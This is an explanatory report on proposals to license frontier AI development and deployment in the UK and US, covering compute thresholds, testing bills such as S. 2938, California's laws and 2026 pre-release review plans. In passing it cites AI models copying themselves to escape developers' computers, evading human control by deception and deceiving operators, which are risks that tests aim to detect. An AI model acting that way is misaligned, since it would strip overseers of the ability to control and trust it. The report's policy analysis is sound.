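# Licensing AI development: the UK's position and the permit requirements proposed in the United States

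## What a licence to develop AI would be

A licence to develop artificial intelligence would be official permission that a company must obtain before training a model. Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States requires one, though some bills in the US Congress would do so for the most advanced systems. Corbett reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) that on 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, turned down calls for a new law. Cappelletti wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Congress had done little so far to restrain the industry and that President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

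The debate in both countries is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Licence" and "permit" mean the same thing. One US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would require companies to submit plans to a new federal department before development and get its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Most current government measures, and much of what campaigners ask for, are weaker than that.

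### The ladder of instruments

The options are easier to compare when ranked from weakest to strongest, with the same three questions asked of each: who has to act first, who has to prove something, and what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Instrument | Everyday example | Who must act first | Who bears the burden of proof | If the authority does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary agreement | A householder asks the fire service to check the smoke alarms | Nobody has to | Nobody | Work goes on |
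| Notification | A café owner registers with the council before opening | The company | Nobody, though the company must report truthfully | Work goes on |
| Mandatory testing | A car's annual roadworthiness test | The company, by submitting the model | Usually the tester, who has to find a fault | Depends on the wording of the law |
| Stop power | A food inspector closes a dirty kitchen | The authority | The authority | Work goes on |
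| Deployment licence | A new building needs a certificate before anyone moves in | The company, by applying | The company | The finished model stays unreleased |
| Development licence | A builder needs a permit before digging the foundations | The company, by applying | The company | Training does not start |

The UK and the US already have the least restrictive form of oversight, voluntary testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, with the consent of the companies that make them. It is not a regulator, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or forbid a release. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and also tests models by agreement. It issues no licences, and its findings do not bind companies.

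*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point for the licensing debate. It says that voluntary schemes build the expertise and testing methods that any later law would need, but that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that a licence would bind, and it warns that regulation can entrench the firms already in the market.

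A notification requirement gives a government information but little else. Even that would be a change, because governments used to learn of new models from public announcements or from companies that chose to tell them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) outlines how the requirement might grow. Companies would first report planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and eventually need a regulator's approval before starting. That last step is a development licence, although each step could look like a modest addition to the one before.

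Whether mandatory testing amounts to a licence depends on the wording of the law. If release has to wait for a satisfactory result, the law is in effect licensing deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill also known as S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Under the text reproduced on congress.wiki, the developer must meet its duties under the programme, such as handing over information about the model's training and architecture, but that clause doesn't require the model to pass a test. On this wording, a company that had done everything asked of it could apparently release a model that had tested badly, or one that the government had not yet tested.

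Under a stop power, a company needs no permission, and officials have to notice a danger, prove it exists and issue an order. The main argument for moving the burden of proof to the company is that it holds most of the relevant facts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissenting opinion in the *Nuclear Tests* case between New Zealand and France. He argued that a party should have to prove that its activity is safe if the activity may cause irreversible damage and the party holds the relevant information.

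The usual proposal is for an AI company to present a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already use the method. The simplest kind of AI safety case would show that the model is incapable of the harm in question, while a harder kind would accept that the model is capable of it and rely on controls around the model. The underlying principle, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024), is that a lack of clear evidence of danger should not be enough, and regulators could demand positive evidence that developers understand their systems and have adequate safeguards.

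When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Evidence about frontier models may often be inconclusive, since Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that there was no comprehensive set of methods for evaluating them. If a model's test results are ambiguous, it stays on the market under a stop power but is not released under a licence requirement.

A licensing requirement is also weaker if applications are approved automatically when the regulator doesn't act. From 1938, an American company's application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration intervened. Amendments in 1962 required the FDA to approve the drug explicitly, according to the agency's history of its work. Both schemes count as approval before sale, but under the first, a drug could go on sale because the office was overworked. That made the scheme much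 like a requirement to notify the FDA, which could then block the sale. It therefore matters whether an AI licensing bill contains an equivalent clause.

### Permission to build and permission to release

An American drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it (Congressional Research Service, 2012). The first permission resembles a development licence and the second a deployment licence. The comparison is inexact because the company has already made the drug when it first applies, whereas an AI developer would need a development licence before the model exists.

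Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for requiring permission at the development stage. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or staff can leak it. Companies test models on small groups and use them in their own operations (internal deployment), so development and deployment are hard to separate in practice. Some models may never reach the public because the company uses them to create other products that it sells. A development licence could therefore require security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. A government could attach the licence to each run or to the whole company.

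The most complete design is in *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A company planning a training run above a large computation threshold first applies for a training authorisation. It must describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow during training, and show that its safety and security measures are in place. During the monitored training run, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company runs the experiments. If the results satisfy the requirements, the regulator issues a document setting out the conditions of lawful use.

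*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might use the model internally without waiting for approval. It also acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them are both major challenges. Aircraft regulators can learn from decades of crashes, but an AI regulator would be writing its first list while the product's failures are still mostly hypothetical.

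A licensing system can also require separate approvals for different kinds of release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) separates approval to train a model from approval to publish its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and from approval to offer access through an API, a connection to a model running on the company's own servers. The distinction matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because a company can switch off an API but can't recall weights that other people have already copied.

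*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) points out that societies rarely restrict the development of a technology in advance, and names nuclear technology and human cloning as the exceptions. Anderljung and colleagues agree that approval at the development stage is less common, but give more examples. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

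The disagreement is about when the danger begins. A deployment licence covers the risk if a model can do serious harm only after release, in which case a development licence mostly adds delay. But a deployment licence comes too late if a model can do harm inside the company or if someone can steal it from there. Even the proponents who set out the case for licences limited them to the highest-risk activities, and thought in 2023 that requiring them for the models of that time could be excessive.

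### Which models a rule would cover

No one proposes a licence for every spam filter, so a rule needs a test for the models it covers. The commonest test is a compute threshold, an amount of arithmetic in training above which the rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A standard estimate of the total is

C = 6ND

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which it trains). The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

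Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above a threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold.

Both thresholds appear in live proposals. S. 2938 would cover systems above 10^26, according to Congress Docket, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets its threshold for "advanced" AI at 10^25, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Only the second proposal would cover the smaller model in the example. For comparison, Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25.

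Governments care about what a model can do, and computation is only a proxy for that. Belfield defends it on practical grounds, because a company knows in advance roughly how much computation it will buy, whereas people often discover a model's abilities after training or even after release. A high threshold also excludes small firms and universities, which cannot afford runs of this size.

The formula gives misleading results in at least two common situations. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N should count only the active parameters, those used for a given token. If the trillion-parameter model above activates 50 billion at a time, its training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter overstates the figure twentyfold and puts the model above both thresholds when it is actually below them.

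Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, because an estimate based only on the original text leaves it out. In this later phase, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that score well. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts, a deliberately high figure, and trains on all of them. That adds 8 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 10^26.

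A carefully drafted law could count both phases, but it would still miss improvements that come from better data or methods. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this defect is general. Nearly every major AI law or draft at that time assumed that progress came mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first long phase of learning from text. As gains come from elsewhere, a regulator can learn less from a fixed number.

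A capability threshold is based on what a system can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest examples such as enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon, or evading human control by deception. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also defines superintelligence by capability, as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks, regardless of how much computation went into the system.

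A company can estimate a model's training computation from N and D months before training starts, but it cannot test the model until it exists. A development licence therefore has to rely on computation or on forecasts of ability, while a deployment licence can rely on test results. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, mention the number of users as another possible measure, and advise lawmakers to allow for changing the measure itself as well as the threshold's value. User counts would suit a rule about harm to consumers but would miss a powerful model that only its maker uses.

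### How a bill becomes law

In the UK, the House of Commons and the House of Lords each debate a bill's principle, examine its clauses in detail and hold further votes. Once the two Houses agree on the text, royal assent makes it an Act of Parliament. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable and usually have a majority there, so a bill they oppose rarely passes. An Act often leaves the detail to secondary legislation, which consists of rules that ministers make under powers the Act gives them. A British licensing scheme could well take that form, with ministers setting the threshold for needing a licence in their rules.

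In the United States any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so introduction is weak evidence that it will pass. The bill goes first to a committee, where most bills stop. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) records that the Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. To become law, a bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical form, which in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and then be signed by the president. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Any bill that has not completed this process when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

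## 2023 and 2024: licences proposed in Washington and declined in London

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It did not propose a bill, although white papers usually precede one. It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which lets people challenge harmful decisions. Existing regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, would apply the principles in their own fields. The principles had no legal force, although ministers expected to give regulators a duty to consider them once Parliament had time.

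Ministers said they were avoiding a statute because rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would be slow to change as the technology moved. They also wrote, in a passage that Anderljung and colleagues quote, that AI's risks "depend principally on the context of its application". On that view, the medicines regulator can deal with a diagnostic chatbot, and nobody needs to regulate the model underneath it. Ministers thought it was too early to write rules specifically for large language models.

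### Altman's request and the Senate framework

Seven weeks later, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which made GPT-4, asked a US Senate judiciary subcommittee for something much stricter. He said the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do as "queen or king for a day", Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

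Altman was less definite about which models should need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that he preferred a list of capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was not for what models could do at that time.

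The other two witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a review like the one for new drugs, in which a company argues that the benefits outweigh the harms and outside scientists check the argument. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which was close to London's position. Hirono doubted that this would work, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed Montgomery on whether these tools should need a licence, she said some potentially should.

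The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. OpenAI has since moved away from its chief executive's proposal. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator cannot block a deployment under the federal framework OpenAI proposed in 2026, whereas the government can under Anthropic's framework.

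Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, turned the idea into a written framework in September 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) would require two groups of companies to register with an independent oversight body: those developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and those developing models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To be licensed, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

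The framework went further than Altman had. It covered models like GPT-4, which was already on the market, and could require a facial recognition firm to get a licence for quite a small model. It lacked much of the detail a bill would need, including a numerical threshold, a deadline for decisions and a rule on whether a company could train a model while its application was pending. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET noted that Congress would have to define the key terms before anyone could license firms appropriately.

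Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but he and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill in that Congress. In May 2024, the Senate's AI working group, which included the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, issued a roadmap that left sector-specific questions to the existing committees, according to the law firm Akin (2024). Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the testing bill, in September 2025.

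### The case for licences, and its authors' doubts

The fullest argument for licensing appeared in July 2023, between the hearing and the framework. Anderljung and colleagues identify three problems with frontier models: dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer expecting or noticing them, nobody can reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly through theft, leaks or open publication. A regulator that can only penalise companies after the fact handles all three badly. A licence lets the regulator act earlier, and the threat of losing it gives the company a reason to keep following the rules.

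They also sketch how risk assessments should decide what happens to a model:

- A chatbot that can answer school biology questions needs no extra restrictions.
- An assistant that helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them, needs strong safeguards, perhaps including identity checks on customers.
- A system that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be deployed, and its developer should consider deleting it.
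- A model with no severe risk that testers can find, but with a lot of uncertainty left over, could be released with limits on who receives the weights and with close monitoring for perhaps 12 months.

The last case is milder than a strict licensing rule, since a company could release a doubtful model under conditions.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that early rules might reflect a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change. Heavy rules could burden research on reliability and safety, worsening the problem they were meant to solve. A regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies for information and might come to serve their interests. The researchers' remedies included subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had overseen. They wanted standards and tests first, then licences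 if necessary. Altman had also described licences as a measure for later systems.

### A duty to report

The first binding federal rule on frontier models was much weaker than a licence. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that threshold. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

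Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it would take about a month.

The order required notification, not a licence, and gave officials no power to refuse a training run or stop the release of a model that had tested badly.

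The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 that would require quarterly reports. In its *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, supported the rules and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### A permit system drafted in full

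The Center for AI Policy had already written the law it preferred, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which it announced on 9 April 2024 (*Release*, 2024). The Act was model legislation, a complete text for any member of Congress to adopt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024). The Act would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers.

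| Tier | Systems | Developer's duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low concern | At first, those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan in advance and test every month; stop training and report if the system reaches 80% on any of the named benchmarks |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with abilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
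| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The first threshold was one hundredth of the one in Biden's executive order, and GPT-4 had been trained with about twenty times as much compute as that first threshold. Existing systems were exempt, but a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would at least have had to register.

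A company planning a high-concern model would have needed four permits: a hardware permit for one specific collection of chips, a training permit for one system with the features named in the application, a permit to possess the finished weights, and a permit to deploy the final version to a stated group of users. It would have had to apply again if it substantially changed the chips, the model or the user base. Developers of specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages.

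The agency would have scored each application. For a training permit, the company had to state the greatest capabilities it intended the model to have, explain why these capabilities were safe, and offer a theory predicting how they would develop. It also needed a compute budget, a plan for halting training if the predictions failed, and protection against the model escaping during training. For a deployment permit, it had to show that the model was "robustly aligned", roughly that it would reliably behave as intended, and that the company could trace the model's use and shut it down. Scores also depended on the applicant's resources and reputation.

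Three officials known as "AI judges", drawn at random from a pool, would decide within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet the deadline. A company that lost could appeal to a board, which could reconsider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts.

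Mowshowitz supported permits in general but disliked much of this procedure. A company could spend heavily on preparing a training run without knowing what score it needed, and the reputation factor let officials favour established firms or punish ones they disliked. The appeals also seemed to him to address the wrong error, because they protected companies from mistaken refusals when the law's purpose was to prevent mistaken approvals.

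The penalties were also flawed, because they would have given a company that expected to be refused a permit a reason not to apply. Training a model after a refusal would have been a felony carrying 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would have been a misdemeanour with a maximum of about a year. The president could also have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could have suspended permits, seized weights or halted frontier work.

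The bill had no congressional sponsor when it was released, according to Politico Pro, as quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and Congress never took it up. By April 2025 the Center for AI Policy had published a successor focused on testing requirements, which is listed on its *Model Legislation* page.

### The objections and the replies

Many people suspected that licences would mainly protect the companies that already had them. Marcus warned the Senate that rules could be so burdensome that only the big companies could comply, while "nothing really happens" on safety. Altman agreed that this was a danger and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But a high threshold does little to help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, because the newcomer faces the full cost of compliance just as it becomes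 a serious competitor.

Capture can also mean that a regulator comes to depend on the firms it oversees. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have barred people from senior posts if they had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. That rule would have removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also have excluded many of the people who best understood the models. Blumenthal had told the hearing that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be outmatched, and that for every regulatory success one could think of five failures. A licensing body would probably have struggled to secure both independence from the laboratories and enough expertise quickly.

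Open-weight models posed a more basic problem. Altman again relied on the threshold, since he did not want to stop open-source developers working on less capable systems. The Center's bill required officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and it forbade automatic refusals. Mowshowitz thought this evaded the issue. By his count, an open-weight model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, because its developer can't trace its users, switch it off or stop others from training its safeguards away. He accepted that result because he believed the risks were real, and he expected supporters of open models to oppose any such law. The critics were right that a licence with those conditions would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of models above the threshold.

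Both sides agreed that the tests were immature. Anderljung and colleagues described existing evaluations as bespoke and said they needed to become more standardised, more objective and better indicators of real danger. A licence that depends on such tests gives officials wide discretion. The Center's drafters accepted that discretion and required the agency to update its criteria at least once a year. The Center's director, Green-Lowe, argued in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the framework had to be in place before AI systems became too powerful to control. The immaturity of the tests is a strong objection to refusing permits on the basis of their results, but a much weaker one to building the agency and collecting reports in the meantime, which is roughly what Anderljung and colleagues had proposed.

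Some opponents thought the whole approach was unlawful. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's bill an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", the American legal term for the government stopping expression before it happens. Mowshowitz replied that such critics said this about every bill. The bill did not become law, so no court had to decide whether it was constitutional.

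### California's veto and a late Senate bill

The bill that came closest to becoming law in these two years was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It did not require a licence. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but developers would have assessed that risk themselves. An early draft, summarised in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, even let developers determine whether their own models qualified for an exemption. The state would have enforced the bill mainly through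 lawsuits by the attorney general.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to the British white paper's reasoning. The two objections are in tension, because a law that met the first would have to cover many more developers. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reported that Newsom asked a group of academics for advice and that their work led to SB 53, a transparency law he signed exactly a year after the veto.

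On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues, including members of both parties and an independent, introduced another proposal in Washington, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation. Before deployment, the developer would run it and submit the results with a written notice. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

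The bill combined mandatory testing with a power to prohibit deployment. The developer had to act first, but the office could prohibit a model only if it chose to open a review and found a reason to do so. Developers did not generally have to wait for the office's approval before releasing a model, although the commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Training required no permission, only compliance with testing and cybersecurity standards. Because the bill defined "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, a company could have used a prohibited model internally. The bill lapsed fifteen days after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

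### London from Bletchley to the King's Speech

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, digital policy spokesperson for Britain's opposition Labour Party, told the *Guardian* that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI models, and gave medicines and nuclear power as examples to follow. The white paper had left these models without a regulator of their own.

The Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took the risks seriously but declined to legislate. In a speech on 26 October 2023 he said the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute,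 now the AI Security Institute, and leading companies made a voluntary commitment to let governments test their models.

Ministers shifted a little in February 2024, in their response to the white paper consultation. They kept the five principles and asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. But they conceded that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, which was a weakness in a policy built on context. They also wrote that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once the risks were better understood. Before introducing binding measures, they would want to know that existing powers and voluntary commitments were not enough, and that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition. This committed them to very little, because they gave no date and no measurable test.

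Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was firmer than the Conservative position but much vaguer than Powell's, since either a reporting duty or a licence would satisfy it. Labour won, and in the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, the King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

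In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but he did not propose a licence.

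## 2025 to August 2026: both governments consider compulsory review of models

After President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order in January 2025, no federal rule specifically required companies to report on their frontier models. The new administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The administration also tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 (Jordamøn, *LLMs on Lockdown*, 2026).

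Neither government was proposing licences during this period. In the spring of 2026, policymakers in Washington again considered a narrower requirement that companies let officials examine a model before its release. British ministers had been promising something similar since 2024.

### State laws that ask for disclosure

While the federal government did not act, California and New York passed the first American laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These frameworks are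 partly enforceable because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own, but each developer largely decides what its framework promises.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to SB 53.

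Neither law requires a permit, so a company that has published its documents can release its model the same day, even if the documents alarm an official.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. Their 2023 framework had called for licences. The new bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and make participation compulsory.

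The duty would fall on anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would apply before training begins, because the definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to start a training run. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

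A developer would have to participate in the programme and, on request, give the department whatever it needed to run the programme. The bill lists the model's underlying code, training data and weights, the software that runs the model, and detailed information about its architecture and training. The bill contains no rules on how the department should protect the weights, although anyone who stole them could run the model.

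The ban on deployment applies to anyone who has not met those duties. "Deploy" means giving access outside the developer's custody and expressly includes open-source release. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, so a year's violation would cost at least $365 million. The fine applies to failure to participate as well as to unlawful release, so the government could fine a company that was still training its model.

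The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. The programme would offer classified testing, including attempts by expert teams to break the model's safeguards. Testers would look for signs of loss of control, deception of the model's operators, and usefulness to foreign adversaries or terrorists. Developers would receive a formal report. The department could recommend ways to contain a dangerous model, but the bill gives it no power to impose them.

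Comparing the bill with a true deployment licence shows the difference:

| Situation | Under S. 2938 | Under a deployment licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company refuses to hand over the weights | Release is unlawful | The application would probably fail |
| The company has supplied everything, but nobody has tested the model | Release appears to be lawful | Release waits for a decision |
| Testing finds a severe danger | Release appears to be lawful | The authority can refuse or set conditions |
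| The company uses the model only internally | The ban does not apply, but the duty to participate does | Depends on how the law defines deployment |

S. 2938 would require developers to take part in a review before deploying a model but would let them deploy it whatever the review found, so it is not a deployment licence.

The bill does not define "participate", so the word could be read more strictly. An energy secretary could argue that a company whose tests were unfinished was not yet participating, or could keep asking for more information. Few companies would release a model while arguing over a fine of at least $1 million a day. The requirement could therefore become a licence in practice, without the deadlines, published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally contain.

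*Review* (2025), a post on the industrial security rules blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation. The bill leads towards regulation, but that outcome is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law to create permits. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan recommending, among other things, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

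The bill provides no new money, so the department would have to pay for the necessary staff and computers from its existing budget. A later U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains a title whose section headings match those of S. 2938.

### Mythos changes the argument in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at a speed that alarmed national security officials. The company gave it to a limited group of organisations under Project Glasswing and did not release it to the public. Britain's AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

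No law had required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and its decision did not bind other developers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities by early May. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use, but several agencies now wanted its model.

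On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering government oversight of models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) described this as required oversight and a sharp reversal of policy. Two days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models which might create vulnerabilities should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would be a deployment licence, and the company would have to prove its model safe to get one.

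Between those two reports, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements provide for evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

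The Commerce Department removed the details of these voluntary agreements from its website within days, which made it harder for outsiders to learn what the companies had agreed to.

### The review order, from compulsory to voluntary

Members of the administration had considered a draft order requiring companies to give officials early access to new models, Mitchell reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). In a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, 82% of voters supported the approach. Some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. That version might have been easier to defend legally, because a president has wide control over what the government buys, while a permit system for private companies needs a statute.

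By 20 May the compulsory element had gone. The leaked draft asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which the government could access the most capable models for up to 90 days before release. It did not specify what would happen if a model proved dangerous.

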